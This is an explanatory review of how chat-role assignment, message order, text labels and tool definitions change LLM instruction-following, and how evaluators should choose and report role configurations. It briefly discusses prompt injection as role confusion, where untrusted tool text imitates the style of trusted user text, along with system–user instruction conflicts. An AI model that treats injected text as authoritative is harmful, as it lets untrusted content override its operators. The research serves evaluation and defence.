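The researchers ran each Qwen model with reasoning on and off. The table gives each model family's range of win rates. The middle column covers conflicts between the user, the tool result and the saved note, in both orders. The last column covers conflicts in which a system or developer instruction came first and one of those three sources came later.

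| Family | Later instruction wins | System or developer instruction wins when first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

When instructions conflicted, Qwen 3 mostly followed the later one. It followed an early instruction from the user, a tool or a note only 11% to 31% of the time, and an early system instruction even less often. Order had little effect on the gpt-oss models, which usually followed the developer message. This is probably because OpenAI trained them to rank developer messages above user messages, although the two model families also differ in their chat formats.

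The win rate leaves out replies that follow neither instruction, and gpt-oss often replied with a question instead of acting. If those replies count as losses for the developer message, its win rate falls from 76% to 51% for gpt-oss-120b and from 63% to 35% for gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model is then no better than Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off.

### The same text in two roles and two positions

To separate the effect of role from that of order, the researchers placed the operator's instruction in four ways. They put it in either a real system message or a user message with the same text label, and either before or after the competing instruction. The task always came last. The table shows how often five of the models followed the operator's instruction over the competing one.

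| Model | System, first | User, first | System, last | User, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 9.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 9.0% | 25.2% | 50.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 22.2% | 29.0% | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning on | 42.3% | 47.1% | Not possible | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (developer message) | 74.9% | 67.9% | 87.6% | 54.2% |

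The missing figure is due to Qwen 3.5's chat template, which rejects a system message that isn't first.

These figures show how misleading a careless comparison can be. Imagine an experimenter who tests Qwen3-14B with the instruction in a system message at the start, then moves it to a user message just before the task. The win rate rises from 9% to 68%, and the experimenter might credit the user role with a gain of 59 points. If W is the win rate, the gain has two parts:

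W(user, last) − W(system, first) = [W(user, first) − W(system, first)] + [W(user, last) − W(user, first)].

Changing the role adds 16 points (the first bracket) and changing the order adds 43 (the second), so order accounts for almost three quarters of the gain.

For gpt-oss-120b, the same move lowers the win rate by 21 points, but how much of this comes from the role depends on where the instruction is placed. Changing the role from developer to user lowers the win rate by 7 points at the start of the conversation and by 33 at the end. Moving the instruction later raises the win rate in a developer message but lowers it in a user message. An experiment that tests the role in only one position could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate its effect elsewhere.

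### Why tool definitions complicate the comparison

In every Qwen model, an instruction at the start won less often in a real system message than as labelled user text. The size and even the direction of the difference depended on the task, so this result does not show that the system role itself weakens an instruction. The table shows the win rate in the system or developer message minus the win rate in the user message, in percentage points, with the instruction first.

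| Task | Tools for the task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool or writing a file | Yes | −49 to −6 | −30 to −9 | −14 and −11 |
| Ordering steps or refusing an action | Yes | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 and +26 |
| Formatting an answer | No | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 and +14 |

When a request includes tools, the chat templates of all these models put the tool definitions in the system or developer turn. An instruction in the system message then appears next to the definitions, while the same instruction in a user message comes after them, in a separate message. Moving the instruction from the system message to a user message therefore changes both its role and its position relative to the tool definitions.

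Models had no tools for doing the formatting tasks, and on those tasks the system message caused no clear drop in any model. This suggests that the tool definitions may cause the drop on other tasks. But they can't be the whole explanation, and the kind of task seems to matter too, because the ordering and refusal tasks also came with tools and the developer message helped gpt-oss on them.

### Splitting a message and moving the task

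Moving an instruction to another role often splits one message into two, and the split alone can change the result. The researchers put the user's instruction and the saved note either in the same message as the task or in separate user messages. Whichever came first won 72% to 95% of the time when they shared a message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. For Qwen3-14B with reasoning off, splitting the message lowered this rate from 85% to 26%, although the words, their order and their role stayed the same.

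The position of the task also matters. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both instructions came before the task. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction. For the drug team, moving an instruction from before the note to after it therefore changes the prompt, even when the role stays the same.

Most of these instructions were one line long. When the researchers put them inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the win rate of an early developer instruction on gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 points, so the exact figures may not apply to longer prompts. The figures also come from tests of conflicting instructions, whereas the drug task has only one instruction. A model that ignores a system message when something contradicts it may follow it otherwise.

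### System messages that lose to user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested conflicts, using six older models. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped the rules, which gave 1,200 prompts in total. The table shows how often the models obeyed a rule given alone, and how often they obeyed only the system message's rule when the two conflicted.

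| Model | Rule alone | System rule in a conflict | With added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The models could follow the rules, so lack of ability doesn't explain the low scores. But the system rule always came first, and the user's rule was always in the same message as the task. If these models favour later instructions, as Qwen 3 does, they would often follow the user's rule even if the system label made them more likely to follow the system rule. Geng and colleagues also tested both rules in one user message, but they averaged those results over both orders, whereas the system version used only one. Their results show that models don't reliably follow the system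 message when it conflicts with the user's, but not how much the label contributes.

The last column is evidence about wording. The researchers added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message and left the roles unchanged. This raised GPT-4o's score by 17 points and Llama 70B's by 18. Repeating the task in the system message lowered GPT-4o's score by 16 points and raised GPT-4o mini's by 12. An experimenter who rewrites an instruction while moving it could easily mistake changes of this size for a role effect.

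Geng and colleagues also found that models prefer some rules to others, whichever message contains them. They measured this with

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that obey each rule when both are in the user message. If a model writes in English 60% of the time and in French 20% of the time, its bias towards English is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 0.5. A study that always put "write in English" in the system message would then overestimate the power of that message. Swapping the two rules, as Geng and colleagues did, prevents this.

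Claims of authority, expertise or general agreement reportedly influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. These claims are ordinary text, so their influence is also an effect of wording.

### A one-word label in the text

A single word can have a larger effect than any of the role changes described so far. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They put a false statement before each question, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option. They changed only the label in front of the statement and counted how often the models chose the false answer.

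| Model | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when given no false statement. The label "Example:" probably signals that the statement doesn't concern the present question. When Zhu and colleagues put a statement labelled "Reference:" inside one labelled "Example:", GPT-5.5's adoption of the false answer fell from 82.6% to 28.2%. The drop suggests that the model responds to how the labels relate to each other, not only to a particular word.

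Even a meaningless label can affect a model's answers. Llama 3 8B chose the false answer 88.4% of the time when the label was the invented word "Zorple:", more often than with any real label. For this model, comparing "Instruction:" with no label would mix the effect of the word's meaning with the effect of having a label.

The effect was much smaller when the model couldn't simply copy an answer. On arithmetic problems with a misleading earlier solution, GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong result. When the false answer was part of a short passage, the gap between the labels "Instruction:" and "Example:" shrank from 84 points to 16.

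These labels are easy to overlook when comparing chat roles. For instance, Rouzegar and Makrehchi's inline prompts had the heading "Examples:", which their chat-turn prompts didn't need. The heading could have affected how the models used the examples, although Zhu and colleagues' figures don't apply directly because their study used false statements instead of worked examples.

### What a role probe measures

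The experiments described so far compare outputs. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) instead examines a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the role of the message containing a token from that token's hidden state.

In ordinary conversations, role and style go together, because user messages tend to contain questions and assistant messages tend to contain answers. A probe trained on conversations could therefore learn to recognise questions and answers without learning anything about the role markers. Ye and colleagues avoided this in four steps:

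1. They took 250 pieces of neutral text, each 1,024 tokens long, from collections of web pages and similar sources.
2. They put the markers of five roles around each piece in turn, producing five copies that differed only in their markers. The roles were system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning.
3. Where a role's markers would have pushed the text further along, they added random filler to the other copies so that the text started at a similar position.
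4. They trained the probe on the hidden states of the neutral text, leaving out the markers themselves.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w(r) · h + b(r)) / Σ exp(w(k) · h + b(k)),

where the sum runs over all the roles k, and training sets the weights w and the constants b. The words are the same for every role, so the probe can only learn how the markers change the hidden states.

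Ye and colleagues then used the probe on a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside a user message, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%. This shows that the probe responded mostly to style, even though it had learned from markers alone.

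They repeated the test on 200 conversations with four models. This time they put text that users had written inside a tool message. The table shows the average probability that the probes gave to the user role and the tool role.

| Model | User role, correct markers | User role, tool markers | Tool role, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
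| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the markers lowered the user-role probability by only 3 to 12 points. This is also a security problem, because untrusted text can imitate the style of trusted text.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models mistake the style of a text for its role. A more cautious reading is that style and markers affect the same part of the hidden state, and style affects it more. The models may also store information about the markers somewhere that this probe doesn't measure.

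### Why swapping system and user markers may change nothing

Earlier studies often found that moving an instruction between the system and user roles left the output unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that position explains this. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message about 100 tokens from the start. If the markers determined how gpt-oss-20b represents system text, the probability of the system role should have risen sharply at the inserted message.

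The probe gave unmarked text at the very beginning a nearly 100% probability of being system text, and this probability fell steadily with distance from the start. It did not jump at the real system message, which got about 5%, much like the unmarked text just before it. If the model treats whatever comes first as the system message, changing the markers around the first message should make little difference.

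The researchers also tested whether the probe could predict behaviour in 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' work. They used the ratio of the system and user probabilities to predict when the user's instruction would win, and got an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the user's instruction won scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The number of tokens alone gave 0.59. The probe therefore measures something relevant to the model's choices but leaves much of them unexplained. The test of position covered only gpt-oss-20b, so other models may behave differently.

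### Can a model tell which messages are its own?

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the hidden states, so any difference had to come from the role. They found a clear effect of the assistant marker in about half of the models they tested.

One of their measures compares distances between the three versions:

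R = distance(user, system) / average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system).

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each, R is 0.2. A low R means that the model represents user and system messages similarly, and its own messages differently from both.

Of 25 open-weight models, 13 represented the text differently when it was in an assistant message, and seven of those could also identify it as their own. The other 12 models did neither. When asked who wrote the text, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 if the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 if it was in a user or system message. The effect depended only on the role, whether or not the model had written the text.

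Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states of six models that recognised their own messages. They replaced the part that marked a message as the assistant's with the corresponding part from a user message, and the models stopped saying they had written the text. The edit also changed some models' moves in a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. But it did not affect answers to questions unrelated to authorship, such as naming the last number in the message. All the models still answered at least 93% of these correctly in every role.

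This distinction helps predict when the assistant role will matter. Changing the role may have little effect when the task is to copy drug names from a note, because the names are the same whoever wrote it. The effect could be much larger when the model has to defend or correct an earlier answer, because that decision may depend on who gave the answer.

### Reconciling the results for gpt-oss-20b

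Results for gpt-oss-20b seem to conflict across three of these studies. In one, the model usually followed the developer message over later instructions. Ye and colleagues' probes of the model responded much more to a message's style and position than to its role markers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model could identify its own messages after reasoning about them.

The differing findings on style and markers are the easiest to explain. Ye and colleagues made style and markers conflict, and style had the stronger effect. Li and colleagues kept the style the same, so they could see the weaker effect of the markers. A model can have both kinds of information and rely on markers mainly when the style gives no clue.

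Position explains part of the remaining difference. In *Position, Role or Label?*, putting an instruction at the start of the conversation in a developer message instead of a user message raised gpt-oss-20b's win rate by only 1.3 points on average, which could be chance. This fits the idea that the model gives early text more weight whatever its role. At the end of the conversation, where the instruction lacks that advantage, the win rate was 25 points higher with a developer message than with a user message. The small average gain at the start combines a loss on tool and file tasks with gains on the others.

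The two studies may conflict partly because they tested different roles. Ye and colleagues tested the system role, which in gpt-oss normally contains fixed text from OpenAI. The other study tested the developer role, whose instructions OpenAI trained the model to follow when developers and users disagree. Markers for one role may have a strong effect even if those for the other don't.

A null result for one role in one position is weak evidence that chat roles don't affect a model's output. Assuming that a large change comes from the role is equally risky. For Qwen 3, order usually has a larger effect than role, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a one-word label was enough to reverse the result for false answers.

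### Control conditions

The drug team can separate the possible causes by changing its prompt in small steps. The recall figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Version | Messages in order | Change from the comparison version | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One user message: note, instruction | Starting point | 0.60 |
| B | One user message: instruction, note | Order, compared with A | 0.74 |
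| C | Two user messages: instruction; note | Message split, compared with B | 0.76 |
| D | System message: instruction. User message: note | Role, compared with C | 0.80 |
| E | One user message: reworded instruction, note | Wording, compared with B | 0.79 |

Of the 20-point gain from A to D, 14 points come from order, 2 from splitting the message and 4 from the role. Comparing only A and D would attribute all 20 to the role. Version E shows that rewording the instruction would help about as much as splitting the message and changing the role combined. If the team wants to use the new wording in a system message, it should test that combination too, because the gains may not add up.

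Several details can spoil these comparisons:

- **Default system text.** Any default sentence should be in a system message in every version, before the instruction in D.
- **Merged messages.** Claude's API would join the two user messages in C, so the team could measure only the combined effect of the split and the role.
- **Tools.** The simplest solution is to offer no tools. If the task needs them, every version should have the same ones, and the team should remember that only D puts the instruction in the same turn as their definitions.
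- **Text labels.** A heading such as "Policy:" should appear in every version or in none. To test the heading itself, the team can compare it with no heading and with a meaningless word.
- **Conflicting instructions.** If a study tests which of two instructions wins, each one should appear in both roles and both positions. Each should also appear alone, to show whether the model can follow it at all.

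The team should also test the role with the instruction at the end, if the template allows a late system or developer message. Both versions would start with the note in a user message, followed by the instruction in either a second user message or a system message. If the role adds 4 points when the instruction is at the start and 15 when it is at the end, the team should report both figures, because an average would not show the effect at either position.

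## Deciding whether role assignment is part of the elicitation setup

The drug team measured five recall figures for one model under its control conditions, from 0.60 to 0.80, and still has to decide which to report. By definition, the elicitation setup includes the role configuration, even if the evaluator never thought about it. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about how to choose that configuration. They could stick to one conventional configuration, search for the best one, or copy the one in the product they are studying.

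### The case for each policy

A conventional layout, such as putting the instruction in a system message and the note in a user message, makes results easy to repeat and compare. It takes no extra work and stops researchers from trying several layouts and reporting only the one that suits their argument. On this view, role assignment is a nuisance variable, like the typeface of an exam paper, and evaluators should hold it constant.

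Roles don't affect all models equally, so using the same role convention for every model can skew a comparison. In Eliav's test, moving 160 rules to the user message helped Claude Haiku 4.5 and hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap between the two models shifted by 15.3 points, so either convention would have favoured one of them.

The case for searching is that a low score may come from an awkward prompt rather than a lack of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, where an underestimate could be harmful. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. Those gains came from elicitation techniques in general, including tools and repeated attempts, so they don't show how much role labels contribute. According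 to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have also drawn out hidden abilities from models long after their release.

If a test copies the role assignment of a deployed product, the results describe a system people use. For example, if a hospital's software puts the instruction in a developer message and the note in a user message, a test with any other layout measures a different system from the one the hospital uses. But the results may not apply to another product, or even to the same product after an update.

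### Matching the policy to the purpose

These policies estimate different quantities. Let S(c) be the average score that a model would get with role configuration c. Then:

- the model's best performance is max S(c), the highest score over all configurations;
- its typical performance is Σ p(c) S(c), where p(c) is the share of real use that has configuration c;
- its performance in one product is S(c₀), where c₀ is the product's configuration;
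- the difference between models A and B is S_A(c_A) − S_B(c_B), where a rule determines both configurations.

Suppose the drug model has a recall of 0.60 when everything is in one user message and 0.80 when the instruction is in a system message. In *Prompts in the Wild*, 64% of prompts had two messages and 27% had one. If people used only these two layouts for the drug task, in the same ratio, the shares would be about 70% and 30%, and typical recall would be 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.74.

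| Question | Role policy | Answer for the drug task |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do at best? | Search, then test the winner on new data | At least 0.80 |
| How does it typically perform? | Sample realistic configurations and weight them by use | 0.74 |
| How does it perform in this product? | Copy the product's configuration | 0.60 or 0.80, depending on the product |
| Which of two models is better? | Follow a rule stated in advance | The difference under that rule |

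The answer to the first question is "at least" 0.80 because a search can only find the best of the configurations it tries. This gives evaluators a lower bound on capability, which gets closer to the true maximum as they try more configurations. They often want an upper bound instead, for example to argue that a model is too weak to help with an attack. An unsuccessful search is evidence that the ability is missing, but another team might still find a prompt that works.

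The weights are the main weakness of the second answer. *Prompts in the Wild* counted prompts in software code, but one application may run its prompt millions of times while another never runs. An average can also hide rare harm. If 2% of requests use a layout that produces a dangerous answer 10% of the time, and the other layouts never do, the average rate is only 0.2%, but that is still 2,000 dangerous answers per million requests. An evaluator studying harmful behaviour should therefore report the rate for each realistic layout as well as the average.

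When comparing models, an evaluator could send every model the same list of messages. This shows what happens when a programmer switches models without changing any code, although the models will still receive different prompts because their chat templates differ. The evaluator could instead use the message layout that each model's developer recommends, which shows how the models compare when programmers follow those recommendations. Both methods are fair, but they can produce different winners, so the evaluator needs to choose one before seeing any scores. To compare the models' best performance, the evaluator would need to search for the best configuration for each model, trying the same number of configurations and using the same amount of test data.

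### The same questions through APIs and apps

The difference between testing a model and testing a product can be large. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions related to suicide in March 2026. The questions ranged from requests for statistics or support to requests for dangerous information, and clinicians had rated the risk of answering each one. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times through an API and 100 times through the public website, collecting 30,000 responses in total. They sent the API requests without a system prompt where the service allowed this.

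The researchers measured how often a model answered directly, with specific information or guidance on the question. GPT-4o mini classified the responses and agreed with human coders on 289 of 300 sampled responses. Through the APIs, 77.4% of responses were direct, compared with 62.2% through the apps. On the questions with the highest risk rating, 24.8% were direct through the APIs and 4.6% through the apps.

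The next table adds up the published results for each question to give a rate for each model.

| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 81.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 66.7% | 62.5% |

Grok ranks second in direct answers through the API but last in its app, while Gemini rises from fourth to first. Any comparison of how directly chatbots answer therefore needs to specify how people access them. These rates don't rank the models by safety, because a direct answer is sometimes right, as when someone asks for help.

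The 30,000 responses come from only 30 questions. Repeating a question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to others. The direction of the difference between the API and the app also varied by question, and on one very-high-risk question it varied by model. Claude answered that question directly every time through the API and never in the app, whereas GPT-5.3 answered it directly once in 100 attempts through the API and 25 times in the app.

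### Why roles alone can't explain the difference

No text moved from one role to another in this study, so it didn't measure whether placing text in the system message contributed to the apps' lower rates. Where an app has a system prompt, the prompt adds text that the API version lacked, and that text might work equally well in a user message.

Apps can also differ from APIs in ways unrelated to the prompt. Cantor and colleagues list moderation rules, memory controls and ready-made refusals, some of which may act after the model answers. The API requests used a temperature of 0.7, and the apps may use a different setting. Two of the published examples of indirect answers mention search results, so some apps were probably searching the web.

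The researchers ruled out a few explanations. They suppressed memory and personalisation in the apps where they could. They compared some responses from Amazon's Bedrock service with responses from Anthropic's own API, to check that Bedrock wasn't adding a filter. They also checked that the Gemini API's default safety filter didn't explain why Gemini was the exception. These checks make the overall difference between API and app more credible, but they don't measure how much each possible cause contributes.

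For Claude and Grok, a follow-up study could get further, because Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their apps. OpenAI and Meta have not disclosed theirs. An experimenter could compare these four versions:

1. the question through the API, without a system prompt;
2. the question through the API, with the app's published prompt in a system message;
3. the question through the API, with the same prompt at the start of the user message;
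4. the question in the app.

The difference between versions 1 and 2 would show the effect of adding the system prompt. Versions 2 and 3 have the same words in the same order, so the difference between them would come from the role and from joining two messages into one. Any difference between versions 2 and 4 would come from the rest of the product, such as moderation or search.

Cantor and colleagues expect applications with their own system prompts to fall somewhere between the API and app rates, but this is a guess because they didn't test any such prompts. A video game developer might tell the model to stay in character as a cheerful shopkeeper, and that could make its answers to a distressed player better or worse than those it gives through the API or the app. The developer would have to test the game to find out.

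Testing a product is harder than testing an API, because companies can update their apps without notice and researchers have to automate their use of a website. Some researchers suggest that companies give evaluators a stable way to query the finished product, which would let them reproduce a deployment without guessing its hidden prompt.

### What the official guidance covers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest thing to an international standard. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance never names chat roles as a setting, but it supports choosing a role policy based on the evaluation's purpose.

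The guidance separates how answers are scored from the prompts and settings that produce them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise prompts depends on the goal, because a prompt poorly suited to a model "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". When the goal is to predict real use, the prompt format and style of interaction should resemble that use.

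Several other passages cover roles implicitly. The International Network includes "how prompts are formatted" in the evaluation protocol and suggests adjusting prompts to match the model's expected format. It asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and prompt templates, and to record every change they try, the reason for it and its effect. Moving an instruction from a user message to a system message would reasonably count as such a change.

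It also warns that a badly configured chat template can make a model perform worse, and recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. Evaluators should fix a faulty template whatever they are measuring, but they still have to choose the roles once it works.

The guidance is mainly about capability. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For tests of agents, it refers readers to other sources, including an example protocol from the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats safety evaluations as tests of propensity that check whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". The role configuration is part of that input, so a report of a propensity result needs to specify it too.

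AISI describes elicitation in terms of prompts, tools, multiple attempts and scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through a task. Under its protocol, researchers should use a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. The published summary doesn't mention chat roles, but exhausting those techniques would require trying more than one way of assigning text to roles.

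In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide's three parts, which cover objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network took its principles of comparability, realism and cost control from this draft. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a second draft, which builds each assessment around the objectives of the organisation that needs it. The announcements don't mention roles, but their emphasis on objectives fits a policy on roles that changes with the purpose of the evaluation.

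Reporting standards come closer to requiring reports to state which message held the instructions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, but all three were comparatively weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail, so readers of such a report have little chance of learning where the instructions were placed.

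*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the context of use it is meant to inform, and to document the protocol. Readers can use these details to judge whether the role configuration suits the claim.

### Objection: there are too many configurations

An instruction, a set of examples and a query can be assigned to the system, user and assistant roles in 27 ways, or 162 if their order can also vary. Adding formats, wordings and sampling settings would soon make a full search impractical.

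Most evaluations don't need to test all 162 configurations. A product test needs only one, and a comparison under a fixed rule needs one per model. Even a search for the best performance can leave out most of them. If the query has to be in a final user message, as it often does on current Claude models, only 18 remain. The team can then shortlist layouts that the developer recommends or that have worked on similar tasks.

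For such a search, The International Network also suggests exploring a few items by hand, perhaps two to five, tuning the prompt on another 70% to 80% of the data, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for a final test. The evaluator shouldn't look at the test items until the tuning is over. With 200 medical notes, the drug team might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. Trying four layouts on the tuning notes would take 584 requests, while trying all 162 layouts would take 23,652.

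The separate final test matters because the layout that scores best in a search wins partly by luck, and the effect of luck grows with the number of layouts compared. Studies that report many comparisons need a statistical correction for the same reason. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the network says that the absolute number of items matters more. With just four layouts to choose from, the team could reasonably move some notes from tuning to the final test to get a more precise figure.

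### Objection: unusual layouts say little about real use

If a model finds more drugs when the whole prompt is in the assistant role, a hospital that uses ordinary user messages will not benefit. This is a good reason to leave unusual layouts out of product tests and estimates of typical behaviour.

The objection is weaker when the evaluator is searching for the best performance somebody could get from the model. The relevant layouts are then the ones that person can use. Someone using a chatbot's website normally writes only user messages. An API customer can also write system messages and, on some models, invent assistant messages. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can put any text after any role marker.

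AISI already uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different skills and resources, and its descriptions of those attackers could include which chat roles they can write messages in. A test of what an ordinary chatbot user could extract should then leave out invented assistant messages, while a test of an open-weight model should allow them. A test of what an API's customers can do should exclude message layouts that the API rejects, even if they worked well on an older model.

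An unusual role layout can also change the task. For example, a prompt made up entirely of assistant messages might raise recall only by making the model list more names, without making it any better at reading notes. Evaluators who search over layouts should therefore choose the one with the highest F1, unless they have a reason to care only about recall.

### Objection: some recent models barely react

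In Eliav's test, moving the rules made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5, so a researcher who uses only that model might see no reason to worry about roles. If newer models keep becoming less sensitive to them, the issue could eventually go away.

The evidence doesn't yet support assuming that a model is insensitive to role assignment. Gemini 3.5 Flash did react in the same experiment. A model can also be insensitive in one situation but not another. For example, gpt-oss-20b was insensitive when the instruction came first but not when it came last. In a comparison of two models, both would need to be insensitive, because otherwise one model's score can still change.

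A small pilot on the actual task is a better guide than a model's general reputation. The drug team could run two or three realistic layouts on its tuning notes. If recall hardly changes, and the pilot is large enough to detect a difference that would matter, the team can use one conventional configuration for the rest of the study and report the pilot as its reason. If recall changes a lot, a single figure for the model would be misleading unless the team also reports the layout that produced it.

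## Testing role configurations and reporting them

A pilot can show that a model reacts to its role configuration. Choosing a configuration and defending the choice takes a longer procedure. Suppose the drug team now wants to screen 500 documents for those that report a side effect. Its prompt has three parts: an instruction, a few worked examples and a query, which is the document to be screened. The team can proceed in this order:

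1. List the parts of the prompt.
2. Choose a few plausible role configurations before seeing any scores.
3. Keep the wording and order the same in all of them, as far as the API allows.
4. Run every configuration on the same documents.
5. Repeat each request several times.
6. Choose a configuration on a development set.
7. Confirm the choice on fresh documents.

### Cutting 27 configurations to four

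With the order fixed as instruction, examples, then document, the team has 27 configurations (3 × 3 × 3) to choose from, but most are easy to rule out.

If the document goes in a user message, nine configurations remain. Three of those put the instruction in an assistant message, which only makes sense if the study is about that role. Two of the remaining six put the examples in a single assistant message, so the model appears to have written the example questions as well as the answers. Another puts the instruction in a user message and the examples in a later system message, which some templates reject.

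That leaves three configurations: everything in user messages, only the instruction in a system message, or both the instruction and the examples in a system message. The chat-turn layout splits the examples between two roles, so the count of 27 doesn't include it. That layout often did well in earlier experiments, and adding it brings the shortlist to four.

Testers can use a survey of real prompts to check whether their shortlist of role configurations resembles what programmers write. *Prompts in the Wild* collected 57,640 different prompts from public Python code on GitHub. About 36% came from a LangChain tool that stores a prompt as plain text without roles, so the survey's figures on roles must describe the other 36,916. About 61% of these consist of a system message followed by a user message, 19% of a single user message and 8% of a single system message.

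The team's shortlist covers the two most common patterns. It leaves out the single system message, which some templates don't accept without a user message. The chat-turn layout is much rarer, since few prompts had more than three messages and only about half of those alternated between user and assistant.

The survey leaves out private code and other programming languages. It also counts each prompt once, however many people copied it. One prompt for answering questions from a document appeared 580 times before the researchers removed duplicates.

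### Running the comparison

Two kinds of chance affect the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise, which comes from having tested these documents and not others, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same document. If a configuration gets document i right with probability p(i), and the team tests N documents K times each, the variance of its average score is

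[ Var(p(i)) + E[ p(i)(1 − p(i)) ] / K ] / N.

The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Repeating requests raises K, which reduces only the prediction noise. Using the same documents for every configuration reduces the effect of data noise on the difference between two scores, because a document that is hard under one configuration is usually hard under the other.

Running 500 documents five times under each of four configurations takes 10,000 requests. The team should send them in a mixed order, because if it finished one configuration before starting the next, a change to the API in between could look like an effect of the roles.

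Five answers about one document still count as one document in the analysis. The team can take the majority answer or average the five results. The average is better if the real application will ask once, because a majority vote measures the performance of an application that asks five times.

Before it sees the development scores, the team also needs to set a rule for choosing a configuration. It could pick the one with the highest F1, or the one with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 80%.

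### A worked example with 500 documents

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the team skips the shortlist and tests all 27 configurations on 500 development documents, 200 of which are relevant, with one answer per document. The table compares the default configuration with the alternative that had the highest recall.

| | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 150 | 164 |
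| Relevant documents missed | 50 | 36 |
| False alarms | 30 | 70 |
| Recall | 150/200 = 75% | 164/200 = 82% |
| Precision | 150/180 = 83% | 164/234 = 70% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The alternative finds 14 more relevant documents but also selects 40 more irrelevant ones, so F1 falls. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how the selected documents are used. If a person reads them all, they must read 54 more documents to find the 14 extra relevant ones. A team looking for rare, serious side effects might accept that.

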